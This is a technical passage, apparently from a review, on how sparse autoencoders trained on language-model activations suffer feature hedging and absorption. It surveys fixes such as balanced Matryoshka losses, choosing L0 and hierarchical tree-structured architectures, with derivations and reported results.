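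The best latent therefore tilts about 17 degrees from the parent towards the child. A latent that points exactly at the parent has no error when the parent is alone and an error of 1 when both are present, for an average of 0.100. The tilted latent has an error of 0.084 when the parent is alone and 0.445 when both are present, for an average of 0.070.

For any parent and child, the formula becomes $\tan 2\theta = 2p_{11}/p_{10}$, where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both occur and $p_{10}$ is the probability that only the parent occurs. The tilt is zero only if the child never occurs, and it grows with the fraction of the parent's occurrences that include the child. Swapping the two probabilities gives a tilt of about 40 degrees.

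A sparsity penalty does little to correct this, because the parent's latent fires on the same inputs whether or not it tilts. Chanin and colleagues compared the loss with l1 weights of 0 and 0.1 and found the minimum in the same place. By direct calculation, raising the weight from 0 to 0.1 moves the best angle less than a fifth of a degree, towards the child.

### Correlation without a hierarchy

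Chanin and colleagues then trained single-latent autoencoders on two features. The first feature occurred on 25% of inputs, and they varied how often the second occurred with and without the first.

| Relation | Second feature's frequency, with / without the first | Second feature's share in the latent | Effect of a stronger l1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% / 20% | None | Not needed |
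| Parent and child | 20% / 0% | Positive | None |
| Positively correlated | 20% / 10% | Positive | Removes it |
| Anti-correlated | 10% / 20% | Negative | None |

In the hierarchical case, the child's component was about a quarter of the parent's in both the encoder and the decoder. The formula above predicts nearly the same ratio, 0.24. The parent and child frequencies are the same ones that produced full absorption in the earlier toy model, where each feature had its own latent.

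The penalty helps only with positively correlated features because hedging makes the latent fire more often only in that case. A latent that includes some of the second feature also fires when that feature occurs without the first. In a hierarchy, the child feature never occurs without its parent, so including some of it causes no extra firing. With negatively correlated features, hedging gives the latent a negative component of the second feature, which cannot cause extra firing either.

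Independent features avoid this problem because of the decoder bias, the constant that the decoder adds to every reconstruction. The bias learned the second feature's direction with a size of 0.2, that feature's average strength. This leaves only the variation around the average to be explained, which is uncorrelated with the first feature. Chanin and colleagues liken the bias to a feature that is always on and so is a parent of every other feature.

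Adding a second latent to the autoencoder eliminated hedging for correlated and anti-correlated features, even with a weak penalty. For parent and child features, however, it replaces hedging with absorption. No width of an ordinary autoencoder avoids both in this toy setting.

A mixed latent is not always an error, though. Shi and colleagues point out that a model can itself merge correlated features when it compresses them. A dictionary that reproduces the merged direction then describes the model correctly, even though it doesn't match the features that generated the data. The toy experiments on hedging exclude this possibility because they fix the features' directions in advance.

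### Measuring hedging in language models

Nobody knows the true directions in a language model, so Chanin and colleagues look for hedging by adding latents. If an existing latent contains part of a feature that has no latent of its own, it should lose that part once an added latent represents the feature.

They train an autoencoder with $L$ latents, make a copy with $N$ extra latents, and continue training both on the same data. Let $\delta_i$ be the difference between latent $i$'s decoder direction in the extended version and in the unextended one. The hedging degree is

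$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \Big( \lVert P_{\text{new}}\, \delta_i \rVert - \lVert P_{\text{rand}}\, \delta_i \rVert \Big),$$

where $P_{\text{new}}$ projects onto the space spanned by the new decoder directions, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ onto the space spanned by $N$ random ones. Subtracting the random projection removes the overlap that training noise would produce. The measure uses decoder directions because absorption of a new child changes the parent's encoder direction but not its decoder direction.

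That last step applies only to new latents that represent children. If a new latent represents a parent, existing child latents that already contain the parent's direction may change too, possibly in part because of the sparsity penalty. The hedging degree also rises with $N$ up to about 250, so its absolute size means little.

The main experiments used autoencoders trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 250 million tokens of training before 64 latents were added and 250 million after. Widths ranged from 128 to 65,536 latents. The hedging degree was much higher in narrow autoencoders, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, and was still above zero at 65,536. At a width of 8,192, BatchTopK autoencoders hedged more when L0 was near the bottom of the tested range (about 5 to 200), but this effect was much smaller than that of a narrow dictionary. BatchTopK autoencoders hedged more than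 those with an l1 penalty, possibly because l1 discourages hedging between positively correlated features. Hedging varied little between layers.

The trend with width needs some caution, because 64 new latents are half the original number at a width of 128 but only one for every 1,024 at a width of 65,536. Even if every latent hedged equally, a smaller share of the latents in a wide dictionary would contain any of the 64 new features, so the average would fall. The one-latent formula also predicts a real decline, since the features still missing from a wide dictionary should be rarer and so cause less tilt. The experiment cannot separate these two effects, but they do not confound comparisons at a fixed width.

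In a case study, Chanin and colleagues added a single latent to an l1 autoencoder with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on links to CSS style sheets in web pages. Of the existing latents, one for "rel", an HTML attribute that specifies what kind of file a link points to, lost the most of the new direction. A style sheet is one such kind, so the case study, though only a single example, looks like a child feature leaving its parent's latent, as the theory predicts.

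### Balancing the levels of a Matryoshka autoencoder

Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by making early latents reconstruct the input without the later ones. The loss for the first prefix is that of a narrow autoencoder containing only those early latents, so squared error tilts them towards features whose latents come later. The smallest prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment had 2,048 latents, within the range where hedging was strongest. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging.

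Hedging adds a positive component of the child feature to the parent's encoder direction, and absorption adds a negative one, so the right mixture could cancel them. To balance these effects, the proposed balance Matryoshka autoencoder multiplies each level's loss by a weight $\beta_m$. It is an ordinary Matryoshka autoencoder when every weight is 1, and a standard autoencoder when only the outermost weight is above zero.

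The first test of the balanced loss used a parent feature that occurred on 25% of inputs and three children, each present on 15% of the parent's occurrences. The inner level contained only the parent's latent. When the inner weight was zero, the parent's encoder direction showed absorption, and when the inner loss alone determined that latent, it showed hedging. At a weight of 0.25, the autoencoder was nearly perfect. Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment shows only that the balanced loss keeps the autoencoder roughly there, not that training from a random start would find that solution.

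A single weight could not balance children of different frequencies. When the three children accompanied the parent 2%, 20% and 50% of the time, the best weight was about 0.17, and the parent's latent still slightly absorbed the rarest child and hedged towards the most common one. This may be because, in the formulas for the two effects, the tilt from hedging grows with the child's frequency, whereas the best amount of absorption in the earlier derivation for nested losses does not depend on it. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each latent but leave this to later work.

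The BatchTopK versions trained on Gemma-2-2B had 32,768 latents in five levels, the smallest with 128, and an L0 of 40. Each level's weight was $r$ times that of the next larger level, with ten training runs for each value of $r$. An $r$ of about 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, did better than both a standard autoencoder and an ordinary Matryoshka autoencoder on three measures: the accuracy of single latents as classifiers, the number of latents per first letter, and a test of whether turning off one concept's latents leaves other concepts intact. Absorption remained low.

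A fourth measure, which tests whether turning off a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier, favoured higher values of $r$. This is puzzling because it should measure much the same thing as the test of separate concepts, and Chanin and colleagues can't explain it. These benchmark scores also vary a good deal between training runs, as *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) points out, though averaging over ten runs helps. The results are reasonable evidence for somewhat lighter inner levels, but weaker evidence that these help by reducing hedging, because the experiment did not report the hedging degree.

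*SynthSAEBench* also suggests that the benefit of the nested losses may outweigh the harm from the extra hedging. Its artificial activations have 768 dimensions and contain 16,384 known features, and 10,880 of these features form trees of parents and children. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of autoencoder on them with 4,096 latents each, so three quarters of the features could not have their own latent. Hedging should be severe in these conditions, particularly for Matryoshka autoencoders, whose smallest prefix had 128 latents. Yet the Matryoshka latents matched the true features best, in direction and as classifiers, despite poor reconstruction.

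### Training with the wrong number of active latents

A dictionary can have a latent for every feature and still mix features if too few latents can be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* treats this as another form of hedging. In its smallest experiment, five perpendicular features each occurred on 40% of inputs, so two were present on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each picked up part of the first, even though training had started from the correct solution. When the correlations were negative, those latents picked up a negative component of the first feature. The paper suggests, for example, that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

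A larger toy model had 50 features, with 11 present on average, and the autoencoders trained on it had 50 latents. With an L0 of 11, the autoencoder recovered every feature. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct.

Squared error explains why too low a value damages every latent. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ are both present, with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, but only latent $i$ is among those that may fire. If latent $i$ tilts towards feature $j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, the error in these two directions is

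$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon\, m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2},$$

which at first falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$, with slope $-2 m_i m_j$. On inputs where the tilt does harm, the error grows only with $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough tilt always lowers the average error. Almost any two features will sometimes meet on an input with too many features for the limit, so almost every latent faces this incentive. When L0 is too high, no feature has to be left out and the incentive is absent.

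The proof leaves out biases, and without them the slope favours a positive tilt even for independent or anti-correlated features. The trained autoencoders, however, showed no mixing for independent features and a negative tilt for anti-correlated ones. The decoder bias probably explains the difference, as in the experiments with one latent, because it removes each feature's average and leaves only the correlation.

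At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had 4.88. Researchers usually compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and by that measure they would have rejected the correct dictionary. For the same reason, the small loss in reconstruction that Bussmann and colleagues found for Matryoshka autoencoders need not mean that these autoencoders have worse latents.

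Starting training with L0 too low can also cause lasting errors. The autoencoder still learned the correct features when training lowered L0 gradually from 20 to 11, but many latents remained wrong when training raised it from 2 to 11.

### Finding a suitable L0

*Sparse but Wrong* looks for the right L0 in the decoder directions. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions should resemble one another. The paper therefore trains autoencoders at a range of L0 values and computes the average absolute cosine between all pairs of decoder directions,

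$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \lvert \cos(d_i, d_j) \rvert .$$

In the toy model with 50 features, this measure was lowest at the true L0 of 11. With only 25 latents for the same features, the minimum moved to 7.6, the average number present among the 25 most common features. A suitable L0 therefore depends on the width of the dictionary. Even at an L0 of 7.6, the latents contained parts of the features that had no latent, so choosing the right L0 did not remove the hedging caused by the dictionary's width.

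In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built from a few latents also worked best at about that L0 on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the paper estimates the correct L0 at roughly 200 to 250. Most of the public autoencoders it surveyed have an L0 below 100.

These figures are less certain than the toy results. In layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was almost flat over a wide range, and the paper recommends the measure more for ruling out values that are clearly too low than for finding an exact optimum. The measure also assumes that the true features are close to perpendicular. If a language model's directions for "corgi" and "poodle" share a component for "dog", a correct dictionary would have a higher $c_{\text{dec}}$ than one that left the shared component out of those directions.

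The classification benchmark may favour a high L0 too. At layer 12, a classifier could combine 16 latents, so it could perform well even if absorption had spread a concept over several of them.

There may be no single correct L0. A blog post on the same research, *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, claims that "the only valid L0 is the true L0". *Sparse but Wrong*, however, reports signs that an L0 of 750 at layer 12 was too high for some latents and too low for others. JumpReLU autoencoders handled high L0 better, perhaps because each latent has its own threshold.

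### Absorption at the correct L0

A numerical example in *Sparse but Wrong* connects a low L0 to absorption. One feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with a second on another 40%. The second never occurs alone, so the first is the parent and the second is the child. The autoencoder has two latents, and only one can fire at a time. The proof fixes the second latent on the child's direction and shows that tilting the first towards the child reduces the average squared error from 0.40 to 0.15. If the second latent can move too, pointing it along $w_1 + w_2$ while the first stays on $w_1$ reduces the error to zero. This is full absorption, so for a parent and child, too low an L0 favours absorption over hedging.

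At the correct L0, both latents can fire together, and a BatchTopK objective favours neither absorption nor the correct features, as the earlier count of active latents showed. An l1 or L0 penalty still favours absorption. The theoretical analysis in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) similarly finds that separate directions for a parent and child are not a stable optimum, and that absorption makes them stable by turning the two into mutually exclusive categories. The parent's latent then represents "starts with S, but is none of the words that have their own latent".

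The correlated features in the trained toy models of *Sparse but Wrong* were not nested, so those experiments do not test the question. The closest test is *SynthSAEBench*, where 34 features are present on average. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied L0 from 15 to 45, and no autoencoder recovered the features at any value. The best F1 score was about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels reached 0.97. As L0 rose, the latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but fired more often when those features were absent. But these autoencoders had only a quarter as many latents as there were features, so hedging could account for much of the shortfall. The benchmark also did not measure absorption separately.

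Results for first letters in Gemma-2-2B provide indirect evidence. In the wide TopK autoencoders, absorption nearly disappeared at an L0 of 160, not far below the range that *Sparse but Wrong* recommends, but precision fell, so the parent still had no good latent. Repeating the *SynthSAEBench* experiment with a latent for every feature, and measuring absorption above and below the true L0, could show whether the dictionary's width is the remaining obstacle.

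## The case for building the hierarchy into the penalty or the architecture

Nested prefixes order the latents but do not link children to their parents. A more direct remedy gives each latent an explicit parent and makes the penalty or the network depend on these links. This idea predates sparse autoencoders for language models. In *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding* (2010), Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues showed how to compute such a penalty efficiently. Sparse coding uses a dictionary, as an autoencoder does, but finds the code for each input by optimisation instead of with an encoder.

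### A penalty that follows a tree

Jenatton and colleagues place the dictionary's latents in a tree that they know beforehand, and aim for codes in which a latent is active only if all its ancestors are. Equivalently, when a latent is off, all its descendants are off too. Each latent $j$ defines a group $g_j$, which contains $j$ and all its descendants. The penalty, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2009, adds up the lengths of these groups:

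$$\Omega(z) = \sum_j \omega_j\, \lVert z_{g_j} \rVert_2 .$$

Here $z_{g_j}$ contains the activations of the latents in group $g_j$, and $\omega_j$ is a positive weight, set to 1 in the calculations below. Each latent's activation counts in its own group and again in the group of each of its ancestors.

The tree norm can keep a weak parent latent active when its child is strong. Suppose the dictionary directions are perpendicular, the input has a component of 0.2 along the parent's direction and 0.9 along the child's, and the penalty weight is 0.3 with the squared error halved. An l1 penalty subtracts 0.3 from each component, so the parent's latent switches off. The tree norm works upwards from the leaves, so it first reduces the child's activation to 0.6. The pair (0.2, 0.6) has a length of 0.63, which the norm then shortens by 0.3, leaving the parent at 0.11 and the child at 0.32. If the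 pair had been shorter than 0.3, both activations would have become zero. Jenatton and colleagues prove that a single pass from the leaves to the root gives the exact solution, in a number of steps proportional to the number of latents.

They tested the norm by denoising images with wavelets, a fixed dictionary of patterns at several scales that form a natural tree. On 12 standard images with a noise level of 25, the tree norm reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 26.4 decibels with one type of wavelet, compared with 25.3 for l1. A gain of one decibel means about 20% less squared error. This is good evidence that a correct tree helps reconstruction, but the test relied on a tree known in advance, which nobody can supply for the concepts in a language model.

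### One joint input under the tree norm

The effect on absorption is easiest to see on the earlier joint input $w_1 + w_2$, which contains both "starts with S" and "short". With unit-length decoder directions, separate latents for the two features each fire at 1, so the flat l1 penalty is 2. In the absorbed code, only the child's latent fires, at $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about 1.41.

Under the tree norm, one group contains both latents and a second group contains the child's latent alone. The costs are therefore

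$$\underbrace{\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} + 1 \approx 2.41}_{\text{separate latents}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{\sqrt{2} + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.83}_{\text{absorbed}} ,$$

and the preference reverses. The absorbing latent has to fire more strongly, and its activation counts twice. Different weights for the two groups would change the size of the difference but not its sign.

However, the reversal depends on two conditions, as the table shows.

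| Penalty and position of the absorbing latent | Separate latents | Absorbed code |
|---|---|---|
| Flat l1, decoder directions of length 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Tree norm, below the parent, length 1 | 2.41 | 2.83 |
| Tree norm, below the parent, any length | 2.41 | 2 |
| Tree norm, separate root, length 1 | 2.41 | 1.41 |

If the decoder direction can grow to length $\sqrt{2}$, the absorbing latent only needs an activation of 1, which gives a penalty of 1 in each group. Jenatton and colleagues bound the size of the dictionary directions for a related reason, and the usual unit-length constraint prevents this in autoencoders.

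The second way around the penalty is harder to prevent. If the absorbing latent is not below the parent but forms a root of its own, only one group contains it and the penalty for absorption is low again. Giving the whole dictionary a single root does not help, because the absorbing latent can sit beside the parent instead of below it, which lowers the absorbed code's penalty by exactly 1. Even with a fixed tree, training determines which concept occupies which position. Jenatton and colleagues expect learned dictionary elements to come to match the tree, but the norm only penalises deep positions more than shallow ones. It does not favour placing "short" under "starts with S". A tree penalty therefore helps against absorption only if something else keeps children under their parents.

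Even then, the version above does not remove absorption completely. If the child's latent takes over a fraction $\delta$ of the parent's direction, the cost on the joint input is

$$\sqrt{(1-\delta)^2 + 1 + \delta^2} + \sqrt{1+\delta^2},$$

which is lowest at $\delta \approx 0.31$, where it is 2.30. Jenatton and colleagues also consider a version that measures each group by its largest activation instead of its length. The cost then becomes $2\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which is lowest without any absorption. A third version counts the groups that contain at least one active latent. That count is 2 for both the separate latents and the absorbed code, so it removes the reward for absorption without penalising it.

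Applying the norm to autoencoders raises further difficulties. Autoencoder activations cannot be negative, and Jenatton and colleagues note that this restriction can set more activations to zero and so break the rule about ancestors. The encoder also computes its activations in one step, without solving the optimisation problem that produces the tree-shaped pattern.

Another approach lowers the penalty for general latents without linking them to any children. Li and Ren's EWG-SAE (2025) divides the latents into groups with a penalty that decays from one group to the next. Suppose that, on the joint input above, the parent's latent has a penalty weight of $a$ and the child's has a weight of 1. Separate latents then incur a penalty of $a + 1$, while the absorbed code still incurs 1.41, so full absorption loses its advantage when $a$ is below about 0.41. If the weight halved from group to group,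 the parent would have to be at least two groups away from the child. General latents fire often, so placing them in the groups with the lowest weights reduces the total penalty the most, but all latents within a group still have the same weight. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* points out that EWG-SAE and Matryoshka autoencoders both change the objective but leave the dictionary as an unstructured set.

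### A small autoencoder for each general latent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* changes the network instead. Its design, H-SAE, starts with an ordinary TopK autoencoder and gives each of its latents a small autoencoder with 16 or 64 sublatents. The arrangement resembles a mixture of experts, a network that runs only a few of its parts on each input. When top-level latent $j$ is among the $k$ most active, H-SAE projects the input into a space of four or eight dimensions that belongs to $j$, keeps the most active sublatent there and projects the result back:

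$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top } k} \Big( z_j d_j + \Pi_j^{\text{up}}\, \text{SAE}_j\big(\Pi_j^{\text{down}} x\big) \Big) .$$

If latent $j$ is not selected, its small autoencoder does not run, so a sublatent can never fire without its parent. The design follows a theory that language models represent a category such as "corgi" as the sum of "dog" and a part specific to corgis. The links between parents and sublatents stay the same throughout training, and only the meanings of the latents change.

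The limit $k$ applies to the top level alone. "Starts with S" and its sublatent "short" together take up one place, so turning off the parent frees nothing. But a top-level latent for "short" that has absorbed "starts with S" would also take up only one place, and the loss does not discourage it. Its main terms are

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \beta\, \lVert x - \hat{x}_{\text{high}} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \beta = 0.1,$$

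where $\hat{x}_{\text{high}}$ is the reconstruction from the top-level latents without their sublatents. The second term is there so that these latents carry meaning and do more than switch their small autoencoders on. On the joint input, the parent and its sublatent reconstruct everything, but the top level alone lacks the child's direction, so the loss is 0.1. An absorbing latent at the top level has a loss of zero. This is the separate-root escape again, and the main obstacle to it is lack of room, since the top level cannot hold a latent for every word. A wider top level should therefore show more absorption.

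The experimental results are consistent with this. The training data were one billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, collected on Wikipedia articles in many languages. On SAEBench's first-letter test, H-SAE had less absorption than a standard TopK autoencoder. Its absorption still rose with width, but more slowly than the TopK autoencoder's.

H-SAE reconstructed the activations much better than a standard autoencoder with the same number of top-level latents. With 64 sublatents per latent, it matched a standard autoencoder that needed four times the computation. Part of this gain comes from H-SAE's looser limit on active units. Both designs select 32 latents per input, but H-SAE can add a sublatent to each, so up to 64 units can be active. A comparison at equal L0 would better measure the value of the hierarchy.

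The extra computation is small because the small autoencoders run only for the selected latents. With 16,384 top-level latents, the main encoder needs about 38 million multiplications per input, and the projections for 32 selected latents add about 0.6 million. Storage grows much more, because each latent's two projection matrices bring the parameter count to about five times that of a standard autoencoder with the same top level.

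The paper also tested whether H-SAE has fewer duplicate latents for the same concept in different languages. A language model translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, and the paper compared the eight most active latents on the last token of each version. Between English and French, the two sets of eight differed by 8.4 latents on average for H-SAE and 9.8 for the standard autoencoder, where 16 would mean no overlap. The other language pairs showed similar reductions. This suggests that the general latents are somewhat less tied to one language, but most of the duplication remains.

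Many of the published examples are easy to read as hierarchies, such as a latent for question words with sublatents for "What", "Where" and "Who". In others, the relation is looser. A latent for marriage has sublatents for engagement and divorce, which are related to marriage but are not kinds of it, and a latent for airports has one sublatent for American airports and another for the token "airport". The architecture ensures that a sublatent fires only when its parent does, but how the two are related depends on the data.

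### Learning the links during training

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) learn the parent of each latent during training. Their design, HSAE (without a hyphen), produces what they call a feature forest. HSAE consists of four JumpReLU autoencoders with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each one reconstructs the input by itself with about 50 active latents. A latent can have one parent in the next smaller autoencoder and any number of children in the next larger one.

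An additional loss compares what each parent adds to its reconstruction with what its children add to theirs. If $C_i$ is the set of children of latent $i$, the loss is

$$\rho\, \Big\lVert z_i d_i - \sum_{j \in C_i} z_j d_j \Big\rVert_2^2, \qquad \rho = 0.01 .$$

In H-SAE, a child adds detail to its parent's contribution, whereas in the feature forest the children together should *equal* the parent's contribution. This changes what a child's latent contains. Suppose the latent for "short" adds $w_1 + w_2$, which includes "starts with S". The squared difference in the formula is then 1 if the parent fires at full strength and 2 if it is silent. If the latent for "short" adds only $w_2$, the two values are reversed. The loss therefore keeps the parent active only when the child's direction contains the parent's, as an absorbing latent's direction does. The general concept keeps its own latent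 in a smaller autoencoder. Luo and colleagues therefore treat feature splitting as a sign of the hierarchy they want to extract, while most other researchers treat it as a fault.

A second mechanism randomly replaces a parent's contribution with the sum of its children's while the smaller autoencoder reconstructs the input. Luo and colleagues give a replacement rate of 5%, but their printed formula would replace 95%, presumably because its two cases are swapped. Every 5,000 training steps, the method reassigns each latent to the parent with the most similar encoder direction, except for the 20% of latents with the weakest matches, which are left without a parent.

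The comparison in the table uses layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. The second column is for four autoencoders that Luo and colleagues trained separately and then linked by the same similarity rule.

| Measure | Feature forest | Separate autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| How often the parent fires when the child does | 77% | 66% |
| How often the child fires when the parent does | 43% | 34% |
| Mismatches between parents and their children | 21.3 | 36.1 |
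| Absorption with 2,048 latents | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Absorption with 16,384 latents | 7.8% | 15.6% |
| Variance explained with 16,384 latents | 71.0% | 71.2% |

The third row counts the parents that fire when none of their children does, or don't fire when at least one child does. A language model judge compared examples from 5,000 pairs and also identified a parent-child relationship more often in the feature forest.

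The forest has no gate, so children can fire without their parents, and in Gemma they do so 23% of the time. In layer 18 of Qwen3-4B, the parent was active on only 35% of the child's firings, compared with 31% for separately trained autoencoders. So the loss moves latents towards a hierarchy but can leave them far from one. However, the forest's co-firing rates are evidence about its latents, whereas a gated design would score 100% regardless of what its latents represented.

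The halving of absorption in the largest autoencoder is harder to explain. Luo and colleagues did not design the method to reduce absorption, and the L0 penalty within each autoencoder is still flat. They suggest that a hierarchy may itself reduce absorption, as in Matryoshka autoencoders. The links could do this by tying the large autoencoder to smaller ones with little absorption, but the experiments do not isolate the cause. The forest loses almost no reconstruction quality, and Luo and colleagues describe the added training computation as modest.

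### Children with unrelated parents

Two latents can fire together for reasons unrelated to their meaning. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from the paper's own autoencoders. One latent had no recognisable meaning but fired on about 20% of tokens, often enough that many narrower latents appeared to be its children. Another latent represented expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", but was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat". It therefore fired whenever a latent for political words did, and the political latent appeared to be its child.

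Cao and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, the reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to detect the inputs on which the child's latent fires, and treat the probe's direction $d^*$ as the true direction of the child's concept. The score of a pair is

$$S = \min\big(d^* \cdot d_{\text{child}},\; d^* \cdot d_{\text{parent}}\big),$$

so both decoder directions have to point partly towards the concept. The political latent and its supposed parent score low, while latents for more specific expressions of time score high. The condition does not work alone either. The probe for a latent that fires on "Monday" matched a latent for number prefixes like "Mon" and "Poly" more closely than the general latent for time. Cao and colleagues use the firing pattern to ensure that the parent is general enough and the direction to ensure that it is relevant.

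Their design, Tree SAE, divides the dictionary into two or four layers. Each latent after the first layer has a parent in any earlier layer or is attached directly to an imaginary root. A gate sets the child's activation to zero when its parent is off. Each layer has its own limit on active latents, for example 26 in the first layer and 6 in the second. Training adds up the reconstruction errors after each layer:

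$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big\lVert x - \sum_{t \le l} \hat{x}_t \Big\rVert_2^2 .$$

This is the Matryoshka loss with one prefix per layer. The gate makes the fully absorbed code impossible for a child below its parent, because the child can't fire when the parent is inactive. But even a very weak parent activation would satisfy the gate. The nested loss pushes the parent to fire at full strength.

Cao and colleagues do not include the score $S$ in the loss. They argue that the layered loss produces high scores anyway, and prove a result for an input that consists only of the child's concept. If the two decoder directions are perpendicular and the concept lies in their plane, the total error is $1 - S_p^2$, where $S_p$ is the cosine between the parent's direction and the concept. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the error is lowest when the parent points straight at the child's concept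 and the child's latent adds nothing. Cao and colleagues mention this as one possible outcome. On real data, the parent must also help reconstruct other inputs, which limits the effect. The loss does discourage unrelated parents, but it does this by pulling the parent towards the child's concept, which also causes feature hedging. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their trained trees still contain pairs that fail the reconstruction condition.

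Tree SAE uses reconstruction error to assign children to parents. Every 3,000 to 10,000 steps, training adds up the loss on the inputs where each possible parent fires. It then assigns children one at a time, each to the parent with the most loss per child. If three parents have totals of 12, 6 and 2, four children are split 3, 1 and 0. Only latents inactive for more than ten million tokens move to a new parent. Children therefore go where there is error left to reduce, and any relationship in meaning with the parent has to develop afterwards.

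This procedure also allows the separate-root escape. Halfway through training, it moves all latents that are still inactive to the root, where no gate restricts them. Cao and colleagues report that the move improves reconstruction and leaves fewer latents unused. But a latent at the root can absorb a parent from an earlier layer, and only the layered loss discourages this. Measuring absorption separately for the moved latents would show whether they absorb parents in practice.

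Cao and colleagues tested the design on layer 5 of GPT-2 small with 24,576 latents and an average L0 of 32 to 80. Tree SAE performed about as well as a Matryoshka autoencoder on absorption and splitting, and both did better than a standard TopK autoencoder. Tree SAE uses the same nested loss as the Matryoshka autoencoder, so their similar absorption suggests that the gate adds little protection beyond that loss. Tree SAE's more distinctive benefit is that it reconstructed the activations better than both of the other autoencoders.

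Tree SAE also had substantially more pairs whose decoder directions were both among the five closest to the probe's direction. This measure comes from the reconstruction condition that motivated the design, so it is not an independent test. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, which indicates that they cover mostly different parts of the parent's inputs.

The main drawback is unused latents. Cao and colleagues report more of them than in other designs, attribute this to the rigid gate, and suggest a softer one. In one experiment, redistributing children reduced the share of unused latents in the third layer from 8% to almost zero. The main experiments, however, applied an extra loss for reviving latents only in the first layer, which improved reconstruction but left more latents unused.

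### Adding further levels

HiSAE extends the gated design to more levels. Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Digging Deeper*, modelled it on H-SAE but allowed several sublatents per parent to be active. In principle, each sublatent can have its own small autoencoder, and so on to any depth, but they tested only two levels.

Hill and colleagues' data come from image classifiers that already represent a set of labelled concepts, and HiSAE divides those concepts further. In artificial pictures of kitchens, for example, it looks for ingredients such as apples and then for variants such as red apples. They used the discovered concepts to label training images for a new classifier. The classifier's average scores (area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) were 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for variants. These averages include only discovered concepts that matched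 a known concept with a score above 0.7, so they do not show how many of HiSAE's latents are meaningful.

HiSAE uses plain reconstruction error, without the term that makes H-SAE's top level reconstruct the input on its own. A parent's latent could therefore act only as a switch for its sublatents, while they carry the shared direction. Hill and colleagues did not measure absorption. They showed that a second level can find concepts below those of the first in image classifiers, but not that the parents' latents are reliable or that the method would work on a language model.

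### Concepts with two parents

All these designs give each latent at most one parent, but many concepts have more. H-SAE learned a latent for the Bay Area with a sublatent for Stanford, which is also a university. In a strict tree, that sublatent can't also be under a latent for universities.

When a feature has two parents, a tree norm can prevent its latent from absorbing one parent but not the other. Suppose an input contains "Bay Area", "university" and the part specific to Stanford, all with strength 1 and perpendicular directions. Stanford's latent is under the one for the Bay Area, and "university" is a separate root. With three separate latents, the penalty is $1.41 + 1 + 1 = 3.41$. If Stanford's latent absorbs "university" and fires at $\sqrt{2}$, the penalty falls to $1.73 + 1.41 \approx 3.15$. With links to both parents, the penalty is 3.83 for separate latents and 4.56 if Stanford's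 latent absorbs "university", so absorbing either parent raises the penalty. A gated autoencoder with a limit on active latents has the same weakness as the tree, since absorbing the unlinked parent frees that parent's place among the active latents.

A penalty can allow a child feature to have several parents. Groups that overlap without forming a tree make the penalty harder to handle, but according to *Learning Hierarchical and Topographic Dictionaries with Structured Sparsity* (2011), the key optimisation step is still efficient if each group is measured by its largest activation. Finding the right links is harder, because each missing link leaves a parent unprotected. An architecture could instead repeat the child under each parent, but that would use more latents and bring back some of the duplication that H-SAE was meant to reduce.

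### Fixed depth and branching

The designs also fix much of the tree's shape before training begins.

| Design | Levels tested | Choice of parent | Active children per parent | Can a child fire without its parent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-SAE | 2 | Fixed | 1 | No |
| Feature forest | 4 | Most similar latent one level up | Any number | Yes |
| Tree SAE | 2 or 4 | Any earlier layer, according to remaining error | Up to the layer's limit | No |
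| HiSAE | 2 | Fixed | Up to a set limit | No |

H-SAE is the most restrictive. Every top-level latent has the same number of sublatents, whether it represents a broad subject or a single word, and only one sublatent per latent can fire at a time. This works for first letters, but if a passage concerns both algebra and geometry, a latent for mathematics can activate a sublatent for only one of them. The other must be represented by a separate top-level latent, which the gate does not protect, or go unrepresented.

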